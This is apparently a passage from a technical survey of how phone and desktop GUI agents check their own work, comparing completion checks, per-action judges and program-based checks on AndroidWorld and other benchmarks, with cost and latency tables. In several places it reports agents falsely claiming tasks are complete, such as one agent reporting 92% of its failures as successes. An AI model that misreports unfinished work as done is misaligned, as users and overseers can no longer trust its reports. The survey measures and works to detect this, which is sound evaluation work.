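| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Success, up to 100 actions | 96.3% | 74.4% |
| Success, official step budget | 81.0% | 64.7% |
| Large-model calls per task | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| API cost per task | $0.104 | $0.060 |
| Time per task | 98 s | 75 s |

The first row uses a corrected scoring program that accepts some valid results AndroidWorld's own program rejects. The correction changed six of the full agent's outcomes. The last three rows also refer to runs of up to 100 actions. The extra 4.4 cents and 23 seconds include both the review and the work that follows it.

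The gain is large, but the review does more than check. When the task is a question, as in 75 of the 348 runs, the agent normally submits its answer during the review. Without the review, it could answer only during a rescue. The large model also uses the review to continue planning. It is instructed to end a plan on any screen it needs to read, look at that screen during the review, and then assign the rest of the work. Reviews added subgoals in 215 of the 348 runs. The large model made 1,828 calls in all, and subtracting the initial plans and the 414 rescues leaves about three reviews per run.

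To exclude question tasks, Zhang looked at the runs without a review that ended because the plan had no steps left. Of these 280 runs, 254 were not question tasks. The agent solved 196 of those 254 tasks without the review and 251 with it. It solved 56 only with the review and one only without it, a split far too uneven to be due to chance. These tasks account for 55 of the roughly 76 extra successes with the review, so answering questions explains only a minor part of the gain.

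However, the comparison can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of planning. In the version without a review, the large model planned on the basis that no review would follow and that the last subgoal had to complete the task. But unless a rescue occurred, it had to plan everything from the first screen, before it had seen what the apps contained.

The review would not have been enough by itself either. When Zhang kept the review but removed the rescues, success fell to 60.3% because 150 runs ended the first time the small model got stuck.

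### Coati's VerifyLoop

Ying and colleagues call Coati's checks VerifyLoop. VerifyLoop combines the check after each action with a completion check, and it stops the agent from repeating an action that keeps failing on the same target. Wherever possible, it relies on evidence the program on the phone has recorded. For example, when the program has repeated an action down a list, the completion check receives a record of the items the program handled and whether it reached the end.

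The researchers tested Coati on AndroidWorld under the official step budget, with three trials using VerifyLoop and one without it:

| | Without VerifyLoop | With VerifyLoop |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of 116 tasks | 1 | 3 |
| Success rate | 89.7% | 86.5% (89.7% in the matching trial) |
| Completions the agent declared | 112 | 299, after checking |
| False completions among them | 9 (8.0%) | 16 (5.4%) |

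VerifyLoop brought no visible gain in success, but a smaller share of the reported completions was false. Over the three trials, the completion check rejected the agent's claim on 61 tasks. The agent then solved 40 of them and correctly reported failure on the other 21. Those failure reports are still useful because the user then knows that the task needs attention.

The evidence for this improvement is weak. With counts this small, chance alone would produce a gap like the one between 8.0% and 5.4% about one time in three, even if the repeated trials were fully independent. The version without VerifyLoop was run only once, so it is also hard to tell whether the checks lowered the success rate. Ying and colleagues attribute the lower average with VerifyLoop to variation between trials. The version without VerifyLoop also had no action checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of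 the completion check.

The 40 solved tasks may overstate what the rejections achieved. If all 61 rejections were correct, then 77 of about 320 first claims were false, including the 16 false claims that the check accepted. That is 24%, three times the rate in the trial without VerifyLoop. Some of the 40 tasks were probably already finished when the check rejected the agent's claim, unless the agent claimed completion more hastily with the checks on.

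### Why the gains differ so much

In Coati's AndroidWorld trials, the backbone model looked at every screen before acting and decided when the task was done. Only nine of its unchecked claims of completion were false, so a perfect completion check could have added at most nine successes, or about eight points. In ScopeAct, the model that reports a subgoal as done is small and sees only that subgoal. Without a review of its work, 58 of the 254 tasks in Zhang's comparison ended in failure. A strong model often sees the result for the first time during the review, and it can then assign any missing work.

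The step budget explains a smaller part of the difference. An agent can use a rejection only if it has actions left, and Coati had far fewer than the 100 that ScopeAct could take. Under the official budget, the gain from ScopeAct's review shrinks from 22 points to 16.

Results from two other agents are closer to Coati's. In both, a strong model chooses the actions:

| Agent | Test | Success without check | Success with check |
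|---|---|---|---|
| Minitap, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 phone tasks, two runs | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| VLAA-GUI, Sonnet 4.6 | 361 Linux tasks, 100 steps | 68.8% | 71.7% |
| VLAA-GUI, Gemini 3 Flash | 361 Linux tasks, 100 steps | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| VLAA-GUI, Gemini 3 Flash | 361 Linux tasks, 50 steps | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| VLAA-GUI, Gemini 3 Flash | 154 Windows tasks, 50 steps | 51.3% | 60.4% |

Minitap's gain is uncertain, and its margin of error runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 11. With Gemini 3 Flash on Linux, VLAA-GUI's check helped slightly when the agent had 100 steps and hurt when it had 50, perhaps because the rejections used up actions the agent needed. On Windows, the same model gained nine points from the check even with 50 steps, mostly on office tasks. Removing the check from VLAA-GUI also removes the running list of conditions that guides the agent, so part of these differences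 may come from the list.

VLAA-GUI's check also left most false completions in place. With Sonnet 4.6, they fell from 105 to 91, and the agent still reported 92% of its failures as successes. The judge and the agent ran on the same model, so the judge may have misread the same screens as the agent.

### What the last screen leaves out

One of Coati's tasks was to hide every listing marked "Sold" in a marketplace app. In an early run, the agent hid one of the six and reported that it was done. The judge accepted this because it was shown only the visible part of the list, and the other five were further down. In another run, the agent hid all six, but the judge rejected the correct result three times because no single screen showed them all. Once the program also gave the judge its record of the list, the task succeeded in all five runs.

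The evidence may also be in another app, for example in a message the agent copied an address from. For such cases, Coati's judge has the last screen from each app, and ScopeAct's large model has its notes.

Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, puts the problem in mathematical form. Suppose that whatever decides the outcome is not visible, and let $s$ stand for what the screen does show. For any judge that sees only the screenshot:

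$$\Pr(\text{accept and wrong} \mid s) = \Pr(\text{accept} \mid s)\,\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid s)$$

A judge that sees only the final screen can't distinguish a successful run from a failed one that ends on the same screen. If one in ten runs that end on a certain screen has failed, one in ten of those the judge accepts will be false completions, however capable the model is. The judge can avoid this only by rejecting every run that ends on that screen or by getting evidence from somewhere else.

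Earlier screenshots are the easiest source of evidence. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, using them raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points over using the last screen alone, depending on the model.

But some facts never appear on any screen. In two of three trials of a task to take a photo, the camera's shutter didn't respond to Coati's taps. The judge still accepted the result, because a viewfinder looks the same before and after a photo. In another task, the agent tapped near the end of the brightness slider, which then looked full even though the setting was just short of its maximum. Ying and colleagues examined seven tasks that a rival agent had solved and Coati mostly had not. Four ended in false completions that the final screens didn't reveal.

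A judge that can read the phone's stored data doesn't have to rely on screenshots. After the agent stops, the judge in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) searches files, databases and settings for evidence that the agent's report is true. On AndroidWorld, it accepted 7.7% of the failed runs as successful, compared with 15.4% for a judge working from screenshots. It also recognized more of the successful runs (87.9% against 69.7%), but it left 18% of all runs undecided.

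The judge had root access, or unrestricted access to the phone's private files, which normally installed apps don't have. AndroidWorld also suits this method particularly well because its official scoring reads the same stored data. Without root access, an agent can still look for the result in the app, for example by opening the gallery after taking a photo.

Stricter demands for evidence also cause false alarms. Abrich tested a system on administrative tasks in simulated hospital and insurance websites. In 24 runs, reloading one browser tab before accepting a result cut the share of runs with an undetected error from 70.8% to 45.8%. But the check rejected five correct runs because part of their evidence was in other tabs. In a larger test, a version that refused anything it couldn't confirm reduced undetected errors from 32 of 52 runs to one. It handed 45 of the 52 runs to a person, and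 the share the agent completed correctly without help fell from 38.5% to 11.5%.

The phone judges that Wang and colleagues tested show the same trade-off. When a run needed approval from at least three of six judging methods, 10% of the accepted runs were failures, and the vote rejected 7% of the successful runs. Requiring five approvals halved the share of failures among accepted runs, but the vote rejected a third of the successful runs.

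A completion check can also miss damage unrelated to the request. If an agent adds the right appointment but accidentally deletes another, the new appointment still looks correct. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore has an independent judge confirm from fresh screenshots that the agent made the requested change and that specified fields that should not have changed still show their old values. The judge can catch unwanted changes only in fields that someone has listed and that appear on the screen.

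### Errors that an end check finds too late

A completion check comes too late for irreversible actions, such as submitting the order for two copies instead of three. Sending the agent back can make matters worse, because it may place a second order to correct the first.

For such actions, Abrich proposes checks just before and just after each step that changes stored data, with no checks between those steps. He estimates that office tasks of 15 to 60 actions typically contain one to three such steps. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72% with 25 checks and about 10% with two. Like MobileGrail, the method depends on recognizing the steps that matter.

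Other errors are reversible but use up the step budget before the agent claims to have finished. In Coati's three trials, about 28 of the 348 runs ended with neither an accepted completion nor a rejected one, and most of these presumably ran out of steps. In one task, the agent opened to-do items one by one to read their due dates, had to dismiss a dialog each time, and twice used up its ten steps. A completion check never runs in such cases, but a check during the task could detect the lack of progress while the agent still has steps left.

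## How many calls, tokens and seconds does checking add?

A judge that checks every action adds about one model call per action. For a task of 13 actions, those calls might cost 6 to 16 cents and take just under a minute. The judge can also change how many actions the agent takes, which can matter more than the added calls because each action requires a proposal, a verdict and a wait for the phone.

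### Counting the calls

Suppose the phone carries out $n$ actions, and the agent needs $a$ model calls to choose each one. The judge checks a share $c$ of the actions. Its rejections lead to $r$ new proposals, and the agent's claims to be finished lead to $k$ completion checks. The total number of calls is

$$N = n(a + c) + r(a + v) + k$$

where $v$ is 1 if the judge also checks the new proposals and 0 if it doesn't. With a check after the action, the agent responds to a rejection by repeating or undoing something on the phone, so the cost appears as a larger $n$ instead.

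An agent that makes one call per action needs 13 calls for a 13-action task. Adding the judge from the earlier worked example raises the total to 27 calls if the agent is 95% accurate, in which case the judge would reject about one proposal per task. This fits the VeriSafe study's finding that judging every action roughly doubled the expense.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a study of coding agents, also accounts for shorter runs. It multiplies the cost of checking every step by $(1-z)\,c$, where $c$ is the fraction of steps checked and $z$ is the fraction by which checking shortens the run. A judge that checks a quarter of the steps and shortens the run by 20% therefore costs a fifth as much as one that checks every step of the original run.

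### Counting the money

The charge for one call depends on its input tokens $x$ and output tokens $y$, and on how many input tokens $h$ the provider has cached. Cached tokens belong to a part of the prompt that the provider has recently processed and kept, and they cost much less:

$$\text{charge} = p_{\text{in}}(x-h) + p_{\text{cache}}\,h + p_{\text{out}}\,y$$

Zhang priced a million GPT-6.1 Sol tokens at $2 for new input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output. If each judge call has 5,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, 13 calls cost:

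| | Nothing cached | 4,000 input tokens per call cached |
|---|---|---|
| Input at full price | $0.130 | $0.026 |
| Cached input | none | $0.005 |
| Output | $0.026 | $0.026 |
| Total | $0.156 | $0.057 |

Caching works only for an unchanged beginning of the prompt, so the fixed instructions have to come first and the new screenshot last. A new proposal after a rejection can reuse most of the rejected proposal's prompt, so it costs little money, but it still delays the agent.

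The example assumes that every prompt has the same length, but many agents add a record of each step to later prompts. If the judge's prompt starts at 3,500 tokens and grows by 250 per action, 13 calls still use 65,000 input tokens in total, but 26 calls use about 172,000, which is 2.6 times as many for twice the actions. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) measured a similar effect in agents that use software tools. Adding planning and verification roles multiplied the calls by 1.6 to 2.2 and the tokens by 2.0 to 2.8. Some runs used far more tokens than average. With one model, the top 5% of runs used about 355,000 tokens or more each, because the agent went through many rounds of rejection and revision.

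Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so the total number of tokens is an imperfect guide to cost. In *NaturalGAIA* (Zheng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), the phone agent Mobile-Agent-E used about 377,000 input tokens and 51,000 output tokens per task on five long tasks. At the prices above and without caching, the output would be 12% of the tokens but 40% of the bill. A judge that explains its verdict at length can therefore cost much more than one that gives a short verdict.

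Some checks add far more cost and delay than the example. *Sherlock* (2025) found that adding a single verifier to a model's output could multiply the cost by up to 53 and the waiting time by up to 29, partly because some verifiers reason over several rounds. A completion check can also be slow, even if it runs only once. The judge from Sun, Yu and colleagues that searches the phone's stored data takes about 100 seconds per AndroidWorld task, with about half of that time spent writing the checks and a third evaluating them. In live tests, each pass used 39,000 to 51,000 tokens, somewhat fewer than the 13 short checks in the example, but took nearly twice as long.

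### Counting the seconds

Let $t_a$ be the time the agent takes to choose an action, $t_j$ the time for a verdict, $t_k$ the time for a completion check and $w$ the time the phone needs to carry out an action and show the result. If everything runs in sequence, the task takes

$$T = n(t_a + c\,t_j + w) + r(t_a + v\,t_j) + k\,t_k$$

At 4 seconds per verdict, 13 checks add 52 seconds. One of Zhang's experiments with ScopeAct suggests that 4 seconds is realistic for a large model that gives a very short reply. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced the small model that picks actions from a list, and its replies took 62 seconds per task. The small model had needed about 18 requests per task. If Sol needed as many, each took about 3.5 seconds and cost 2 cents, so 13 would cost about 25 cents. Calls that involve more reasoning take longer. According to ScopeAct's instructions to its planning model, each call keeps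 the phone waiting for 5 to 30 seconds.

### Eleven agents on the same large model

Zhang also compared ScopeAct with ten other agents on AndroidWorld, using GPT-6.1 Sol wherever an agent's design required a large model. Each agent attempted each of the 116 tasks with three different sets of details and had up to 100 actions and 30 minutes per task. The averages below include failed runs, and the last column is the average time divided by the average number of actions.

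| Agent | Success | Sol calls | Actions | API cost | Time | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileUse | 83.6% | 85.0 | 26.6 | $0.863 | 464 s | 17 s |
| Minitap | 92.8% | 37.5 | 14.5 | $0.542 | 230 s | 16 s |
| SeeAct-V | 87.9% | 30.3 | 14.6 | $0.421 | 215 s | 15 s |
| M3A | 88.8% | 28.1 | 13.5 | $0.627 | 235 s | 17 s |
| T3A | 85.3% | 27.6 | 13.3 | $0.512 | 177 s | 13 s |
| V-Droid | 52.0% | 24.1 | 20.8 | $0.093 | 231 s | 11 s |
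| MobileWorld PE | 91.4% | 18.7 | 18.6 | $0.396 | 175 s | 9 s |
| EcoAgent | 36.5% | 18.0 | 31.2 | $0.367 | 808 s | 26 s |
| ScopeAct | 96.3% | 5.3 | 14.3 | $0.104 | 98 s | 7 s |
| MAI-UI-8B | 68.1% | none | 30.5 | none | 291 s | 10 s |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 56.0% | none | 11.6 | none | 128 s | 11 s |

ScopeAct also made 18 calls per task to its small model, and the cost and time include them. The last two agents run entirely on small models, and several others use one alongside Sol. The API cost excludes the hardware for models Zhang ran himself.

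MobileUse, which has judges at three levels, took twice as long as M3A. Both needed about 17 seconds per action, but MobileUse took roughly twice as many actions. It made 3.2 calls per action, compared with 2.1 for M3A, but its calls were shorter on average. When Zhang cut off the same runs at the official step budget, the times were much closer, at 244 seconds for MobileUse and 203 for M3A.

The comparison doesn't show whether MobileUse's judges caused the extra actions, because the agents also differ in how they plan, what they read from the screen and when they give up. A failing run can continue for up to 100 actions, so an agent that fails more often tends to use more calls, tokens and seconds on average. The differences in success are also uncertain, since M3A's success rate had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across the three sets of tasks, which is larger than Minitap's lead over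 it.

Comparing two pairs of agents gives a rough estimate of what screenshots and a second call add. T3A, which resembles M3A but reads only text, made the same number of calls per action, but each action took 4 seconds less and cost 0.8 cents less, so screenshots seem to account for a noticeable part of M3A's expense. MobileWorld PE makes one Sol call per action, and M3A makes a second one to assess the result. Each M3A action took 8 seconds longer and cost 2.5 cents more. If the second call explains the whole difference, assessing 13 actions would take 104 seconds and cost 33 cents, about twice the estimate in the worked case. But MobileWorld PE also uses a small model to locate its targets, so the check is not the only difference between the two agents.

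ScopeAct's test with and without its final review is better controlled. The review added 4.4 cents and 23 seconds per task, or about 2 cents and 11 seconds for each extra large-model call, including follow-up work.

### Extra and saved actions

At M3A's rates, each extra action costs about 4.6 cents and takes about 17 seconds. Three unnecessary actions caused by false alarms would add about as much time as the 13 verdicts did.

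A judge can also save actions. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that a reflection of 0.5 to 2 seconds can shorten a task if it prevents several slow actions, such as loading heavy web pages. On a phone, most of the saving comes from the model calls the agent avoids. Suppose a task takes 13 actions without a judge, at 17 seconds each, and the judge adds a 4-second verdict to each action. The judge saves time if it shortens the task by at least three actions. With caching, saving two actions is enough to cover the judge's monetary cost.

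Even simple rules can bring part of this saving. ScopeAct uses rules to interrupt its small model when it gets stuck. Without them, the agent took 16.0 actions per task instead of 14.3 and needed 6 more seconds. Applying the rules takes no model calls, but an interruption triggers one.

### Which parts can overlap

A check before the action always adds its full time. With a check after the action, the agent can start on its next proposal while the judge compares the screens. If the judge accepts the last action, the two calls together take only as long as the slower one:

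$$t_{\text{step}} = \max(t_a, t_j) + w$$

If a proposal takes 8 seconds and a verdict takes 4, the check then adds no waiting time unless the judge finds an error. If the judge finds one, the agent discards the new proposal, which has already used a model call.

Running calls in parallel saves time but not money. In the desktop study by Abhyankar and colleagues, one agent made at least four planning calls at once, and a judge then chose among the results. Judging accounted for 22.5% of the task time but only about 15% of the model charges, because every planning call added to the charges, while together the calls took only as long as the slowest one.

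The model can also start work while the phone is still responding. *PastForward* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier runs to predict the next screen, begins the next call on that prediction, and keeps the work only if the real screen matches. In its AndroidWorld runs, the agent had taken the same action on the same screen before in 21% to 27% of steps, and the same next screen followed in just over half of those cases. The prediction could therefore be right for between one in nine and one in six steps.

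*MobileExplorer* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the time when the phone is idle and the model is working. Its program taps promising buttons, notes where they lead and returns to the starting screen before the model answers. The agent needed 9.2 actions per task instead of 10.9. But when the program lacked the part that reliably restores the starting screen, success fell from 50.9% to 39.7%, lower than with no exploration. Such taps would also be unsafe near a button that pays or sends something.

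### When the screen changes during the wait

Delay can also make an action invalid, because the agent chooses it from a screenshot and the screen can change before the action reaches the phone. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) cite measurements of 4 to 15 seconds between screenshot and action on Android. They call an action stale if it was valid on the screenshot but a change on the screen has since made it invalid. With one agent on 100 desktop tasks, 17.4% of the steps were stale.

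*AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens on a phone. An agent correctly found a cinema in a list of results and decided to tap it. While the model was working, the app inserted an AI-generated answer above the list, which moved the cinema down. The tap landed on a different item and opened the wrong page, and the agent needed extra steps to go back.

A check before the action lengthens the delay between the screenshot and the tap. Suppose something moves or covers the agent's target once a minute on average, at random times. A tap made 6 seconds after the screenshot then has about a 10% chance of being stale. A 4-second check raises that to 15%, or from about 1.2 to 2 stale taps in a task of 13 actions. A judge given only the original screenshot can't detect the change, so it may approve a tap that was right when the agent proposed it but no longer is.

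A check after the action needn't have this effect if the agent takes a new screenshot once the verdict arrives. If the agent reuses the judge's screenshot to save time, the delay returns. The judge also needs a screenshot taken after the screen is ready. On the same desktop tasks, 9.6% of steps led to a screenshot taken too early. A judge that sees a half-loaded page may report a failure and make the agent repeat an action that worked. There is little agreement on a safe delay, as the standard scripts for desktop agents pause for anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds after an action.

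Checking the screen again just before a tap can catch some changes, but it can also slow tasks down. Su and colleagues tested PUSV, a method that compares the area around the target with the earlier screenshot before every click. The share of stale steps fell from 17.4% to 12.2%, while the average task time rose from 666 to 701 seconds. The agent discarded 15 seconds of model output per task because the check rejected its clicks. With another model, tasks became slightly faster.

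On web pages that change constantly, PUSV lowered the first agent's success rate from 39.5% to 33.3%. Su and colleagues explain that comparing pixels can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that affects the click. The drop is about three of 49 tasks, averaged over three runs, so the evidence is only moderately strong.

Zheng and colleagues found that errors in carrying out actions were the most common kind of failure in the agents they tested. They attribute these errors partly to screens that change while the model is working and partly to models giving the wrong position for a button.

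### When the run reaches a time limit

AndroidDaily has 350 tasks in 94 commercial apps, and the agents run on real phones. Each run ends after 60 steps or 40 minutes. Gemini 3 Pro needed twice as long per step as Gemini 3 Flash and completed slightly fewer tasks:

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per step | 14.7 s | 30.0 s |
| All tasks | 62.0% | 58.6% |
| Tasks with up to two conditions | 69.4% | 74.2% |
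| Tasks with three or more conditions | 58.0% | 50.0% |
| Tasks in one app | 62.7% | 63.0% |
| Tasks across several apps | 59.5% | 41.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro, the slower model, did better on tasks with few conditions but fell far behind on tasks across several apps. Sui and colleagues attribute its poor results on those tasks to the time limit, which its longer runs often exceeded. The pattern fits that explanation, but each model ran only once and a model judge scored the results, matching human reviewers on 87% of the runs they checked.

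At 30 seconds per step, 60 steps take 30 minutes of model time, which leaves ten minutes for the phone's delays and for slower steps. A judge that adds 4 seconds per step would use four of those minutes. With a judge as slow as the agent, the run would end after 40 steps, even if the phone responded instantly. AndroidWorld's step budget doesn't count the time a judge adds.

A slower model isn't necessarily worse. Gemini 3 Flash took 14.7 seconds per step and did much better than Seed1.8, which took 7.9 seconds and completed 46.3% of the tasks. Models specialized in operating screens didn't show a similar advantage for slower models. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B took 25.6 seconds per step and completed 21.6% of the tasks, while UI-TARS-1.5 took 7.0 seconds and completed 42.3%. Because these comparisons are between different models, they don't show how extra reasoning or a judge would affect any one of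 them.

### Models that run on the phone itself

Running the judge on the phone keeps screenshots private and removes the network delay and the provider's charge. Its speed depends heavily on the phone and the software. The first four rows below are measurements of models choosing actions, and the last is for MobileGrail, the small judge for irreversible actions. The right-hand column shows how much time 13 calls of that length would add.

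| Model and phone | One call | 13 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, Snapdragon 8 Elite, text only | 1.3 s | 17 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Snapdragon 8 Elite, with screenshot | 5.4 s | 70 s |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, Galaxy S26 Ultra | 8.6 s | 111 s |
| MAI-UI-2B, Galaxy S24 | about 40 s | about 520 s |
| MobileGrail, recent phone chip | 4.7 s | 61 s |

The first two rows come from *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026). They ran their model on the phone's neural processing unit, a part of the chip designed for such calculations, and cooled the phone with a fan. Huang and colleagues measured the 40 seconds with a smaller model, but they used different software and compressed the weights less. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to speed.

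The time a check adds also depends on how its tokens split between input and output. On the Galaxy S26 Ultra, Park and colleagues measured 2.6 seconds for processing the prompt and 6.0 seconds for writing the reply. A judge that writes only a short verdict would avoid much of the writing time. After the reply, the phone took 2.5 seconds on average to show the next screen, and more than 5 seconds in the slowest tenth of steps.

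But a judge that compares two screens must process more input. In the tests by Chen, Ni and colleagues, the text prompt averaged 648 tokens, and a screenshot added about 1,130. Converting the image into tokens took 1.7 seconds, and processing those tokens took about another 1.7. A second screenshot would raise the time for one call from 5.4 to nearly 9 seconds, unless the program can reuse its work on the first. Running the judge and the agent at the same time probably helps less on the phone than in the cloud, since both would have to share the same chip.

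Local calls also use the battery. Chen, Ni and colleagues' figures imply about 10 joules for each text-only call, or about 130 for 13 calls. Their app kept the model loaded for five minutes after a task so the next one could start without a 9-second delay. With the standard software, that idle time used another 120 to 150 joules, about as much as the 13 calls, because the loaded model kept the processing unit awake. Letting the unit sleep while the model stayed in memory cut the phone's standby power from 0.76 to 0.22 watts.

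## How can the checks be made cheaper?

The most reliable way to save is to have an ordinary program check whatever it can read from the phone, and to use model calls only for the few actions that change something important. Judges that answer in one word or run on a small model also cost less per verdict. But agents built around such models have sometimes saved money without saving time, or failed more tasks.

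### One-word verdicts

*Advancing Mobile GUI Agents* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes V-Droid, a phone agent that avoids nearly all the writing that makes long verdicts slow and expensive. Its judge scores every possible action, without a separate agent to propose them, and the phone carries out the one with the best score.

At each step, a program reads the accessibility tree and lists what the agent could do with each element, such as tapping it, scrolling it or typing into it. The program adds a few actions that no element represents, such as going back or declaring the task complete. The list averages about 50 actions. For each one, the program asks a model with 8 billion parameters whether the action would help to complete the task. The model doesn't have to write a reply, because the program needs only the probability of "Yes" or "No" as the first word. A small additional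 layer turns this into a score $V$, and the agent chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A_t} V(\rho_t(a))$$

where $A_t$ is the list of possible actions and $\rho_t(a)$ is the prompt that asks about action $a$.

The 50 prompts for each step are identical up to the final question, so the model can process the shared part once instead of 50 times, keep the result and work through the questions in batches. All the questions for one step then require about 1,100 tokens of new input, roughly as many as a single screenshot. On one consumer graphics card, reusing the shared part cut the decision time from 7.8 seconds to 1.0. Adding a second card reduced it to 0.7 seconds.

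If the action the judge selects is to type into a field, another model call has to supply the text. In a sample of 2,000 tasks, 12% of actions needed such a call. Without one, a decision took 0.44 seconds.

### Training the scores

This method doesn't work with an untrained small model. Llama-3.1-8B, the model inside V-Droid, completed none of the AndroidWorld tasks before training. GPT-4 completed 34.5% in the same role. It often gave high scores to several actions or low scores to all of them, so the program had little basis for choosing one.

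Dai and colleagues therefore trained the small model on pairs of actions from the same screen, one right ($a^{+}$) and one wrong ($a^{-}$). Training reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(V(a^{+}) - V(a^{-})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the right action leads by 3 points, the loss falls to 0.05, and if it trails by 3, the loss is 3.05. The model thus learns to separate the right action from the alternatives on the same screen, which is all the agent needs to choose correctly.

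Each step with 50 possible actions provides 49 pairs, so even a modest number of recorded tasks yields many pairs. About 2.5% of the pairs came from screens that an agent had reached by mistake, where the right action was to undo the last one. When the researchers used too many of these, the agent kept pressing *Back*.

V-Droid completed 15.0% of AndroidWorld's tasks after training on 9,000 pairs and 59.5% after training on 110,000. The second result was 9.5 points higher than that of the best earlier agent in the comparison. Part of the gain comes from having the model score actions. After training on the same 55,000-pair collection of task records, the scoring model completed 47.4% of tasks, compared with 35.8% for a model that picked a number from the list and 27.4% for one that wrote out its reasoning and action.

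The scores also show when the agent is unsure. If one action scores far above the rest, it is probably right, and if several scores are close together, the agent is more likely to be wrong. In the last two rounds of data collection, a simple threshold on this spread was 71% to 76% accurate at predicting whether a step was right. Dai and colleagues used it to decide which steps people should correct. They suggest that an agent could also reason longer on these steps, but they didn't test this.

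### A fast decision inside a slower step

The 0.7 seconds cover only the decision. A full step took 3.8 seconds, or 4.3 in another version of the paper, because GPT-4 then spent about 3 seconds updating a written record of what had happened. This update resembles the summary call in M3A and partly serves as a check after the action.

V-Droid chose actions very quickly but still depended on a slower model to assess the results. When Dai and colleagues replaced that assessment with a bare list of past actions, the success rate fell from 59.5% to 40.0%, and the agent tended to repeat itself.

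In Zhang's comparison of eleven agents, V-Droid completed only 52.0% of the tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol as its large model. It took 231 seconds per task, about as long as M3A, and each action took about 11 seconds instead of 3.8. V-Droid still called the large model slightly more than once per action, presumably to update the record and supply missing text.

V-Droid's calls, however, cost less than half a cent per action, about a tenth as much as M3A's, excluding the hardware for the small model. Under the official step budget, V-Droid was also faster than M3A, taking 147 seconds per task compared with 203, but it completed only 45.7% of tasks. Using a far newer large model didn't raise V-Droid's success rate above the 2025 result, probably because the same small model from 2025 still chose every action.

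### Comparing screens with a program

Coati avoids a separate model call on simple steps by having a program on the phone gather the evidence. After an action, the program reduces the before-and-after screenshots to a coarse grid of brightness values and records which cells changed and how close they are to the element the agent touched. It also compares the text on the two screens and reads the element's state, such as whether a switch is now on.

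The program includes these findings in the next request, where a fast model judges the last action and picks the next one. Coati's fast model is Jev, a decision model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. A decision model chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each without writing text.

Certain evidence from the program overrides the model's verdict. The program reports that nothing happened only if no cell in the grid changed. Any change on or beside the target, however small, counts as evidence of an effect, because a switch or a counter may alter only a few pixels. This should keep false alarms rare, but an unrelated animation next to the button could presumably be mistaken for an effect.

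On seven everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or turning on the dark theme, this fast route cut the median time from 64 to 39 seconds and the average number of tokens by 25%. Ying and colleagues report comparable success. But the fast route also replaces the backbone model's choice of action with a much quicker one, and they didn't test the lighter check alone, so the 25 seconds saved can't all be credited to it.

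The savings are largest when an agent has to do the same thing many times. The backbone model plans the repetition once, and the program then applies the action to one list item after another. It records an item as done only if the item's control has visibly changed, so it checks every repetition without calling a model. Ying and colleagues tested this in a marketplace app they had built, with five runs for each entry except the last, which had three:

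| Task | Time, backbone model at every step | Time, fast route | Tokens, backbone model at every step | Tokens, fast route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the first ten listings to favorites | 140 s | 50 s | 145,000 | 21,000 |
| Add six named listings to a comparison | 309 s | 57 s | 304,000 | 33,000 |
| Hide every sold listing | 210 s | 63 s | 245,000 | 39,000 |
| Refresh until a price drops | 100 s | 92 s | 101,000 | 90,000 |

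In the last task, the price was several rows below the refresh button. The program could not detect when to stop, so it returned the task to the backbone model, and most of the saving was lost.

On a real phone, the fast route completed all 27 runs of nine other tasks, compared with 26 when the backbone model decided every step. The average time fell from 138 to 105 seconds, although the agent took 13.2 actions per run instead of 10.4. It had to wait for the backbone model 67 times in total, down from 285. The fast route was slower on one task, typing in an app with a custom-drawn screen. The program had no accessibility tree there, so a model had to interpret each screenshot.

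Ying and colleagues did not use the fast route in their AndroidWorld trials, because most steps in those tasks require the agent to consider the instruction and the screen together. The results above therefore come from simpler tasks than those used to measure most success rates for phone agents.

V-Droid's tests better isolate how much a program can contribute. In one version, a rule-based program compared the text on the screen before and after each action and wrote a short note, for example that an *OK* box had appeared after a tap on *Save*. V-Droid completed 46.1% of the tasks with these notes, 40.0% with only the list of actions, and 59.5% with GPT-4's summaries. The rules thus provided about a third of the improvement that GPT-4's summaries did, and they took almost no time.

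### Reading typed text back

Typing is especially easy for a program to check, because the intended text is known exactly. To enter text, Minitap's backbone model specifies only the field and the words. A program then selects the field, types the text, requests a fresh accessibility tree and compares the field's contents with the intended text. The backbone model receives the full contents and the result of the comparison, so it can correct a missing letter or a word changed by the keyboard before submitting the form.

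Favreau and colleagues built this check after examining an earlier, simpler version of their agent, which failed 42 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. In 12 of those failures, the agent treated its text entry as correct when it was not. Checking the field was enough to detect these errors without a judge.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the benefit. In its summary, "verified execution" adds 7 percentage points, but in its results, success falls from 100% to 85% without the check on typed text. The 12 failures in the earlier version amount to about 10% of the tasks, so either figure is plausible. The paper also lists drops for eight other components. All nine drops add up to 86 points, but the finished agent was only 36 points better than the earlier version, so the components' effects evidently overlap, and 15 points is probably too much to credit to this check alone.

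Still, even a 7-point gain would be larger than most of the gains from the trained judges described earlier, and the check takes no extra model call. However, it works only on fields whose contents appear in the accessibility tree. It also compares the field with what the agent meant to type, so it accepts a wrong phone number if that is the number the agent meant to type.

### Checking only the actions that matter

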